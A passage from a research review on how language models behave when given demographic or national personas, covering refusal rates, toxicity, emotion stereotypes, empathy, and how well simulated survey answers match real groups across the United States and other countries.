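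By this test, GPT-4 treated personas unequally in four categories and Mistral 7B in all 12. Variation by race and variation by sexuality each exceeded the control variation in six of the seven models. Five models refused "Black person" more often than any other racial persona, with an average refusal rate of 9.0 per cent compared with 4.3 per cent for "white person".

Refusals depended heavily on the word used for a group, which the paraphrases cannot show because they contain no words for identities. Gemma 7B refused 28.7 per cent of requests as a "black person" and 3.0 per cent as an "african-american person", although the two groups largely overlap in the United States. On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused a "homosexual person" three times as often as a "gay person". A researcher who tests only one label per group could easily mistake a reaction to the word for a difference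 between groups.

### Toxic text

Toxicity classifiers score the wording of a text, usually from 0 to 1, so a character who swears cheerfully can get a higher score than one who calmly argues that some people are inferior. Classifiers may also learn the prejudices of the people who rated their training data. In a set of tweets that Luz de Araujo and Roth reused, raters with stronger racist beliefs tended to find African-American English more offensive. If a persona makes a model write in this dialect, a classifier trained on such ratings could score the text as more toxic than it is.

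The prompt can also distort the score. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), the gender templates in the TrustGPT toxicity test skew its results towards exaggerated toxicity about women. When a model is used as a judge, its ratings also depend on whose view it takes. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026), telling a model which group's perception of offence to reproduce improved its ratings for most groups but worsened them for Hispanic women.

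*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of toxic personas, provides little evidence about demographics. It tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT with 90 personas: 69 historical or public figures, 12 common names from six countries, and 9 characters such as "a normal person". None was a plain demographic description such as "a woman".

The model's average toxicity was 0.11 without a persona, 0.14 as "a normal person", 0.15 as businesspeople and 0.40 as dictators. Female personas averaged 0.22 and male ones 0.26, but these were named people with their own reputations, so the difference cannot be attributed to gender. The method also raises the scores, because the prompts asked for negative remarks and each score is the highest of five replies. If one reply in ten is toxic, about 41 per cent of sets of five contain at least one toxic reply.

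Deshpande and colleagues also reported how often the model answered, because a model that refuses nearly everything would otherwise look harmless. Without a persona, it answered prompts that called for toxic text 13 per cent of the time. This rose to 38 per cent with the persona "a normal person", which has no demographic content.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to Chinese in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collecting more than 1.4 million texts about 240 social groups from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They found systematic gender differences in refusals, and some combinations of persona and target group raised toxicity more than 40-fold over the model's default. A ratio like this can exaggerate the harm, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.40 is also 40-fold. Most of the personas again came from the 2023 list of public figures, so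 this study also doesn't show whether a purely demographic persona makes a model more toxic.

### Anger for men and sadness for women

Emotional tone can mean the feelings a model attributes to a persona or the model's manner towards a user. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) studied attributed feelings in *Angry Men, Sad Women*. They gave five models (GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) the persona of a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion the persona would feel in each of 7,586 real events.

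Three wordings and five models produced 113,790 answers for each gender. The models chose anger in 11.6 per cent of the answers for men and 6.2 per cent for women, and sadness in 6.1 per cent for men and 9.3 per cent for women. Llama 2 70B attributed anger to men five times as often as to women, while Mistral 7B showed the smallest gender differences overall.

The people who described the events had also reported what they felt, so the model's answers could be checked against their reports. For this test, Llama 2 13B had to choose from seven emotions. For each emotion, precision is the share of the model's choices of that emotion that were correct, and recall is the share of reported cases that the model identified. Recall divided by precision equals the number of times the model chose the emotion divided by the number of times people reported it.

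| Emotion and persona | Precision | Recall | Chosen relative to reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.8 times |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.6 times |
| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.0 times |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 2.1 times |

The model thus attributed too much anger to men and too much sadness to women. This is strong evidence of a stereotype in one older model. It does not show that men and women are angry equally often, because the survey participants gave an example of each emotion and did not report how often they felt it. The persona prompts may also have increased the differences, because they were the strict ones that Gupta and colleagues used.

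One-word labels also hide mixed feelings and partial refusals. When asked how it would feel to be insulted by a man, Llama 2 13B with the woman persona first refused, then answered "hurt" and explained why. With the man persona, it answered "anger". A search for only refusal phrases or only emotions could miss part of the first answer.

The feelings that more recent models attribute to groups also differ from what people report. In the abortion survey, Black women worried less about being judged than White women did, by 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In four of the five models that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, simulated Black women worried more than simulated White women, by up to 0.22 points. The survey dates from 2011, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so women's worries may have changed, but that alone would not explain the reversal.

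### Empathy towards different users

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) studied how models respond to a user's identity. The user stated an age, gender, culture or some combination of these, then described one of 300 emotional experiences. An automatic classifier gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for emotional warmth, understanding, and exploration (asking about feelings the user has not mentioned).

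The largest differences were in exploration. The table shows how much each score changed from the same model's score with no identity stated.

| User's stated identity | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking culture | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Confucian culture | −0.61 | −0.84 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| Aged 0 to 17 | +0.05 | −0.22 | −0.27 | +0.34 |
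| Aged 55 or over | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Male | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.22 |
| Female | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.17 | +0.23 |

Men and women received similar scores, and the effect of age depended on the model. Culture had a more consistent effect. When users also stated an age and a gender, Confucian culture still lowered exploration more than any other culture did, by 0.42 to 0.51 points across all four models.

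The models also had to name the emotion in each experience. Malik and colleagues used a dictionary of emotions to convert these words into intensities from 0 to 1. Telling the models that the user came from a Confucian culture lowered the intensity of anger by 0.01 to 0.05. The difference between male and female users was at most about 0.01, with no consistent direction. This difference is much weaker than the stereotype in the 2024 study, but the experiments differ in their models, measures and whether the identity belongs to the model or the user. The models were also poor at the task, naming the emotion that the person had reported in fewer than one in five cases.

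A lower exploration score does not necessarily mean a worse reply, since some users may prefer advice to questions. But the wording of the replies suggests that stereotypes influenced them. "Filial" and "piety" were among the words that most distinguished Llama 3 70B's answers to users from Confucian cultures. The prompt encouraged this by asking for a response "based on my description and identity". It also banned the phrase "I cannot", so a search for that phrase would have found few refusals even if the model had been reluctant to answer some users.

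## Comparing simulated and real answers by gender, age, race and education

The case for synthetic respondents began with American political surveys. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues put people's demographics into the prompt, and the model's answers reproduced broad patterns in the survey results. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers matched those of some demographic groups better than others. They interpreted the models' answers as a reflection of the people involved in designing the models, rather than as the models' own opinions.

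A simulation can match a survey's overall results closely and still be badly wrong about a small group it was meant to include. If a group makes up 10 per cent of a survey and the model misses its answers by 20 points, the overall figure moves by only 2 points. The literature remains divided on how well language models represent demographic groups. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on the question, 29 per cent of which reached a positive conclusion.

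### Whose ratings models reproduce by default

Occhipinti and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on text ratings. They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven of them were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The models rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, the politeness of 3,718 workplace emails and the intimacy of 1,992 tweets, all on a five-point scale. The same texts had already been rated by 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education, with about six ratings per text.

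Without any profile in the prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Race made the largest difference. On the 0-to-1 agreement score, base models scored 0.089 higher with White raters than with Black raters, and instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher. The first gap is equivalent to moving 36 per cent of the probability by one step on the rating scale, and the second to moving 19 per cent. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters.

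Every model agreed more with college-educated raters than with those who had only finished high school. Agreement was nearly the same across genders, with an average gap below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

Part of the racial gap in alignment scores comes from the smaller number of Black and Asian raters. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the group sizes, the gaps shrank, but scores were still highest for White raters in the instruction-tuned models and in most base models.

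The scores show that a model's errors are smaller for White graduates, but not that it takes their point of view. A model that had only learned the average rating would also come closest to whichever group contributes most to that average. Either way, a developer who uses a model in place of human raters does not get a neutral rater by leaving demographics out of the prompt.

### What a demographic profile changes

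Naming the missing group in the prompt helped base models a little. Adding a profile improved agreement in 10 of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group by gender, race and education. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, a profile improved agreement in five, made no difference in two and reduced it in five. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also reports no consistent gain across 15 models from demographic prompting alone.

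The average effect was near zero because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. In the instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened it for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. Telling a model to rate as a Black person reduced its agreement with Black raters by 0.033, the largest loss for any single attribute.

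Nearly all of the reduction in agreement came from the offensiveness task. The Black profile lowered agreement on that task by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving 30 per cent of the probability one step further from Black raters' answers. The Asian and woman profiles each lowered it by 0.035. On intimacy, only the Black profile reliably lowered agreement, by 0.018, and on politeness no minority profile lowered it.

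Stating both race and gender did not fix this. Across the three tasks, the Black man profile lowered agreement by 0.019 and the Black woman profile lowered it by 0.036, while the White man profile raised it by 0.009. On offensiveness, the Black woman profile lowered agreement by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

Occhipinti and colleagues say the profile improved the models' match with majority groups and worsened it with minorities. That description fits the results for race well but the results for education poorly. The profile improved the match for people with only a high-school education, whom the models had matched less well to begin with, and worsened it for people with graduate degrees.

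### Overshooting the real difference

An accurate demographic profile would change a model's rating by as much as the group's own ratings differ from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the Reddit comments 0.052 more offensive than raters did on average. The Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times that difference. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but the woman profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

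These shifts combine any general change in how a model rates texts with any difference the profile introduces between groups. For politeness, the models' average rating without a profile was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any profile that raised ratings improved the score. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. For offensiveness, raising ratings took the models further from the human ratings, and the correlation between the size of the upward shift and the change in agreement was −0.93.

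Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes the general change and leaves the difference between the two simulated groups. The table shows these differences, calculated from the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report. They are approximate because not every group rated every text.

| Task | Comparison | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
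| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Woman minus man | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Woman minus man | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
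| Intimacy | Woman minus man | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

In ratings of offensiveness, the base models reproduced the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models made it 50% larger. The instruction-tuned models also produced a gender difference that did not appear in the human ratings.

Results on the other tasks were less consistent. Both types of model reversed the difference between Black and White raters on politeness, much as most models did in the abortion survey described in the previous section, but the instruction-tuned models got it nearly right on intimacy. The difference between the Asian and White profiles on politeness was nearly correct because the White profile raised the ratings more than the Asian profile did. The Asian profile should have lowered them, though, since Asian raters gave lower ratings than average.

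The same models exaggerated one group difference, reversed another and got a third about right. The term "stereotyping" describes the offensiveness results better than it describes the whole study.

Among the instruction-tuned models, size had a correlation of 0.85 with agreement, but across all 23 models it had almost none (0.016) with the effect of a profile. Larger models judged the text better, which raised their scores against every group, but they were no better at reproducing the differences between groups. Differences between base and instruction-tuned models suggest that later training has some effect. The data cover three English-language tasks, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in the leading commercial systems.

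### When the survey average does better

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with responses to ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

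Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Losing to the survey average takes a fairly large error. Suppose that a survey's average support for some policy is m, and that a group's support is m + d. The model predicts m + b + k × d, where b is its error about people in general and k is how strongly it scales the group's difference. Then:

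model's error = b + (k − 1) × d

error of the survey average = −d

If the model is right about people in general (b = 0), it does worse than the average only when it more than doubles the difference between groups (k > 2) or reverses it (k < 0).

For example, suppose support is 40 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another, with a survey average of 50 per cent. Using the average as the prediction for both groups gives an error of 10 points for each. A model that predicts 45 and 55 per cent halves the difference between the groups but is still more accurate than the average, because it is off by only 5 points. Predictions of 25 and 75 per cent put the groups in the right order but are off by 15 points, which is worse than the average. A model can also do worse by overestimating support in both groups, as with predictions of 60 and 70 per cent, which are off by 20 and 10 points.

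Ratto found that the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions, they erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Two models could misrepresent the same group on the same question in different ways, so one model's agreement with a survey is little evidence of how another model would answer.

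The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because a researcher who uses synthetic respondents instead of a survey does not have the survey average. But many researchers do have a reliable overall figure and want a model only for the breakdown by group. For them, the simulated breakdown would on average be worse than having none.

### Black adults, Republicans and small groups

Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", synthetic respondents that each represent a particular person, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* The prompts contained profile information, and the researchers compared the simulated results with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

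Pew's findings matter here because many of the more favorable studies use the same kind of polling data. Pew does have a stake in the question, since it surveys people and says that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. The polling company Verasight has a more direct commercial interest. For its fourth study of the subject, Verasight tried to build the strongest simulation it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that synthetic samples reproduced the broad partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions and failed on almost everything else. The average error was about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents, and it reached 30 for some small subgroups.

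The largest errors in such a list are partly due to chance, because they are the worst of many comparisons and the human percentages are uncertain. In a poll with 50 people in a subgroup, the human percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points. An average error of 15 points for whole racial groups is harder to attribute to chance.

Synthetic respondents seem to do worst for groups that are hard to survey, which is where researchers are most tempted to use them. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that performance deteriorated substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. A model that infers a person's politics from race will often be wrong about Black Republicans, even if it is often right about Black Americans as a whole. Overall estimates of public opinion could also change by ten points or more when the model was given the same facts about each respondent in a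 different order.

Political party can affect accuracy more than gender, age, race or education. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on two survey questions, one of them about vaccine safety. All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. On vaccine safety, errors fell as education rose, although the least educated group had only 21 people. On the other question, respondents aged 56 and over had the largest errors in every model. Errors were similar for women and men, and neither sex nor family income had a clear effect once the other characteristics were held constant.

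These six characteristics explained little of the variation in the models' errors, which was mostly between people who shared the same characteristics. On the vaccine question, the six together accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors, 13 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Exaggerating differences while flattening groups

Some researchers report that models exaggerate the differences between groups, and others report that models flatten groups. A model can do both at once if its answers vary too much between groups and too little within them. The table shows a made-up example with two groups, each containing ten people and ten simulated respondents, all answering on a scale from 1 to 5.

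| Respondents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, group A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| People, group B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Model, group A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Model, group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3.9 |

Among real respondents, the two groups' means are 0.4 points apart and their answers overlap almost completely. In the simulated answers, the means are 1.0 point apart and the groups barely overlap, while the average variance within a group falls from 1.12 to 0.09. The model therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups and flattens the variation within them, and a comparison of only the means or only the spread would miss one of these effects.

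In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of their 2026 Pew report, Smith and colleagues found that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* argues that models stereotype groups rather than flatten them. It measures this with η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. On the General Social Survey, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers about gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in answers from the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for models.

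But η² also rises when a model flattens groups, because less variation within groups makes the total variation smaller. In the example above, group membership explains 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 74 per cent in the model's. If the model kept the correct distance of 0.4 between the means and only flattened the groups, group membership would still explain 31 per cent. If it exaggerated the distance but kept the human variation within groups, the figure would be 18 per cent. A high η² is therefore a sign of distortion, but we can't tell from it whether the model exaggerated the distance between groups, flattened them, or did both.

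Sample size also matters, because the human figures come from the full survey and the model's from about 100 simulated respondents per question. Even an attribute with no effect on the answers will appear to explain about (G − 1)/(N − 1) of the variation, where G is the number of categories and N is the number of respondents. For five to seven categories and 100 respondents, that is 4 to 6 per cent. On the General Social Survey, the model's figures exceeded the human ones by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of the typical excess, but not for a figure of 67 per cent.

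The same study also measured errors that could affect decisions. For example, a marketing team might ask which group is most likely to hold a view, and how far ahead of the others it is. The models named the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases and inflated the gap between the highest and lowest groups two- to fourfold. Small samples and flattening also widen this gap. In the example above, 30 per cent of people in group A and 40 per cent in group B choose 4 or 5, whereas the model gives 0 and 90 per cent.

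On other topics, models instead understate the differences between groups. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 American survey participants and compared the models' answers to 20 questions about climate change with the participants' own. The models made less concerned groups seem more concerned and more concerned groups seem less so. Their answers also showed the same gender difference in every racial group, which matched White and Hispanic Americans but not Black Americans. A test of gender alone might have missed this error, which appears only when gender and race are considered together.

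The evidence that simulated answers vary less within groups than real ones is more consistent, though much of it is indirect. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares predicted answers with people's answers to a 2026 survey. The predicted answers varied less than the real ones on six of nine questions about transport and housing. For how often people had walked in the past 30 days, the predicted variance was 0.02 and the observed variance was 0.13. The predictions varied more on two questions, about using one's own vehicle and having trouble getting to medical appointments.

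In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, seven of eight sets of predictions varied less than people's answers, and the least varied set had only 24 per cent of the human variance. Using the most common of ten answers as each prediction contributed to this by removing variation between runs. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which uses surveys on economic inequality and national identity, also reports flattening. It warns that the problem may be worse than measured, because surveys rarely include enough people in small or intersectional groups to test them.

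When researchers estimate a group's average, exaggeration is the main danger and flattening may do no harm. Flattening is worse when they test how a questionnaire works or look for the range of views in a group, because it removes the unusual answers they are looking for.

### The conflict over Black and White personas

Most of these results suggest that models represent Black people less well than White people. But in Lutz and colleagues' survey test, simulated answers were closest to real ones for Black personas and furthest from them for White personas.

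Part of the conflict could come from comparing different quantities. Occhipinti and colleagues measure the default agreement and how much a profile changes it, whereas Lutz and colleagues measure agreement once the persona is in the prompt. A group's agreement could fall when its profile is added and still be higher than that of other groups. This did not happen in the rating data. Without profiles, the instruction-tuned models were 0.047 closer to White raters than to Black raters. Adding profiles lowered agreement for Black raters by 0.033 and raised it slightly for White raters, which widened the gap to at least about 0.08.

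The task is a better explanation. Rating an insult differs from answering an opinion poll, and in the rating study the harm to Black raters disappeared when the task changed from judging offensiveness to judging politeness. Lutz and colleagues used 100 questions, and a different 100 could have favored another group. The difference between ratings and polls cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ratto, Pew and Verasight all used surveys and found larger errors for Black respondents or for racial minorities in general.

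The reference data also differ. Some groups in the rating data had only one rater per text, which lowers their scores, while a national poll usually has many more people in each group. This difference would support Lutz and colleagues' result. But White raters still scored higher in the instruction-tuned models after correcting for the number of raters, and the later surveys don't have the single-rater problem.

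How alignment is scored may matter most. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model with evenly spread answers appears to represent the most divided groups best. An overconfident model, which puts nearly all its probability on one answer, will instead score best with a group whose members mostly agree on that answer. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Lutz and colleagues tested, was usually this confident. If Black participants agreed with each other more on those 100 questions, such a model would appear to represent them better even if it had no more information about their views.

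This is a conjecture. One could test it by scoring a prediction that assigns 100% probability to the survey's most common answer, along with the uniform and midpoint predictions described earlier, against each racial group's answers.

The finding of Lutz and colleagues looks like an exception tied to their questions, models and score. Studies using several sets of human data and newer models have found the opposite, that models represent White people better. The evidence for this is strongest for offensiveness ratings and surveys in the United States, and it does not justify assuming the same for every question.

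### Findings by attribute

The table shows the results for all four attributes. The text-rating figures come from Occhipinti and colleagues, and the effects of adding a profile are for instruction-tuned models.

| Attribute | Text ratings | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Default agreement is almost equal. On offensiveness, the woman profile lowers agreement by 0.035 and adds a difference that people do not show. | Errors were similar for women and men on two questions. Ratto found that models sharpen sex differences on some questions. On climate, they miss the gender pattern among Black Americans. |
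| Age | Base models are generally closest to the oldest raters and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest. No age profile has a clear effect. | People aged 56 and over had the largest errors on one of two questions. The evidence is thin. |
| Race | Default agreement is highest with White raters. The Black profile lowers agreement by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. | Ratto found lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities, and Smith and colleagues found large errors for Black adults. Lutz and colleagues found the smallest errors for Black personas. |
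| Education | Default agreement is highest with college-educated raters. Profiles help for high-school and college education and hurt for graduate degrees. | Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education. Errors on vaccine safety also fell as education rose, but the least educated group was small. |

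## Testing nationality personas and moral choices

Most of the surveys in the previous section covered Americans. To test nationality, researchers use a survey, usually the World Values Survey, that asks people in many countries the same questions. They give a model a persona from one country, such as "a person from Egypt", and score its answers against those of participants in Egypt.

If the Egyptian persona's prompt is in Arabic and the American persona's is in English, a difference in their answers could come from the persona or the language. A model may answer differently in Arabic even without a persona, because it learned from different texts in that language or because the translated question has a slightly different meaning. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgments varied with the language of the prompt. Testing every persona in every language separates the two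 effects. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) does this by combining English and Chinese prompts with an American cultural instruction, a Chinese one or none, which gives six versions of each question.

### Early results from 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues built a test from World Values Survey and Pew questions and asked models how someone from a given country would answer. *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2024) reports that Durmus and colleagues found that models leaned towards Western opinions and that naming a country corrected this only inconsistently.

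In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each persona in both English and Arabic. They paired 303 Egyptian personas with 303 American ones that differed only in region. Four models answered 30 questions, each in four phrasings. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for near misses. It excludes questions that both real people in a pair answered the same way, so it focuses on differences between the two countries.

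| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT 13B | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Every model matched the Americans better than the Egyptians in both languages, by about 12 points on average. The prompt language changed the scores by less than 5 points. Arabic improved the match with Egyptians in three models, but in mT0-XXL it improved the match with Americans even more, so that model's gain doesn't seem to reflect knowledge of Egypt. Because every prompt contained a persona, the scores measure how well the models matched each country but not how much the personas contributed.

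### Personas and forecasts in newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four more recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They used four types of prompt. One was just the translated question. The other three also named a country. For Egypt, they added "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

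The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the human answers, compared with the same model's answers in English with no country named. Scores range from −1 to 1, and negative scores mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
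| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from the human answers. The translation column is only roughly comparable with the others, because its reference group is everyone interviewed in that language rather than the people of one country. Personas brought all four models closer to the human answers, but much of the change was in the wrong direction or went too far. With a persona, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.193 but ended up only 0.031 closer to the human answers.

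Forecasts did better than personas in three models, but the scoring may favor forecasts. The study has 21,008 responses, one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. The Earth Mover's Distance between a single answer and a group is the average distance from that answer to the members' answers, so it is smallest when the model picks the group's median. Asking how "someone" from Egypt would answer may encourage a more typical choice. The result doesn't show that forecasts would reproduce the disagreement among Egyptians. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that prompts based on national or demographic labels often miss both a country's position and its diversity of answers.

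Forecasts helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where they made Qwen3-235B's match worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large and well-known contrasts better than small ones. Answers about religion improved most, while trust in institutions remained difficult. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated institutional trust in India and missed the high trust that Chinese participants reported.

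Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, but it gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the forecast questions, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. Many of its refusals were in Arabic, so its average leaves out questions that other models answered.

### Models and their home countries

A model built for a country's language may not represent its people better. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais 2 8B, an Arabic-focused model, on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. A persona improved its match by only 0.004, and a forecast worsened it by 0.022. For the same countries, forecasts improved the match of the four general models by 0.036 to 0.121. Jais's small size may explain much of this difference.

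Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared small models from three countries using one question, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Their 63 personas combined country, sex, age and education. The table shows the average Earth Mover's Distance between the models' answers and those of the matching human groups, scaled to between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

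| Model | American personas | Chinese personas | Slovak personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.436 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.306 |
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.173 | 0.249 |

Slovakia replaces Poland, which the latest World Values Survey does not cover. No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model did worst on China. That model mostly answered 7 or 8 even with Chinese personas, whereas 52 per cent of the Chinese participants answered 1.

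The low distances for China in the other two models may partly reflect how concentrated the Chinese answers are, since overconfident models match such groups more easily. Gemma's reported answers also conflict with its score. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, but the Chinese average was 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would have a distance of at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47. The Qwen result is more consistent, but one question about religion cannot show how well a model represents a country's values in general.

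### Separating nationality from language

Another group of studies uses the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire whose 24 main questions produce scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave it to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. When the prompt named no culture, most models' scores were closest to those of the United States. Naming a culture moved the scores of seven of the eight models towards that culture's, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China, although two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

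Each of the six scores includes a constant that the researcher chooses, so the distance between a model's scores and a country's published scores depends partly on that choice. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the difference between the scores of a model's Saudi and American personas, which cancels the constant. They tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it 12 matched pairs of personas in English and Arabic.

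Let d be the list of six differences between the model's Saudi and American scores, and h the same list for the published scores of the two countries. Two measures compare them:

share = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

The share measures how much of the published difference the model covers in the right direction, while the discrepancy also counts errors in other directions. In English, the share was 87 per cent, but the discrepancy was 62 per cent. Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than American ones on long-term orientation, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one. The model also nearly tripled the published difference in indulgence.

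In Arabic, the share fell to 62 per cent. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri wrote the instructions, including the persona, in one language and the survey question in the other. The table shows the share for each combination. These figures differ from the ones above because they use a different prompt format.

| Instructions and persona | Question in English | Question in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
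| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Changing the question from English to Arabic lowered the share by about 29 points, while changing the language of the persona lowered it by only about 4. For example, Saudi personas agreed more strongly than American ones that people should never break an organization's rules, but this difference almost disappeared when the question was in Arabic. There was only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be its wording rather than the language. When the prompt contained no persona, Arabic did not make the model answer more like its Saudi personas. Using the language of the prompt to represent a country therefore tests something different from giving the model a persona from that country.

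Adding other attributes to the personas weakened the effect of nationality. In English, the share fell from 96 per cent when personas had only a country to 85 per cent when they also had an age and gender. Age changed some scores more than nationality did. The published scores come from different years and samples, so Asseri and Asseri treat them as a rough benchmark rather than as the correct answers.

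### Judging other nations

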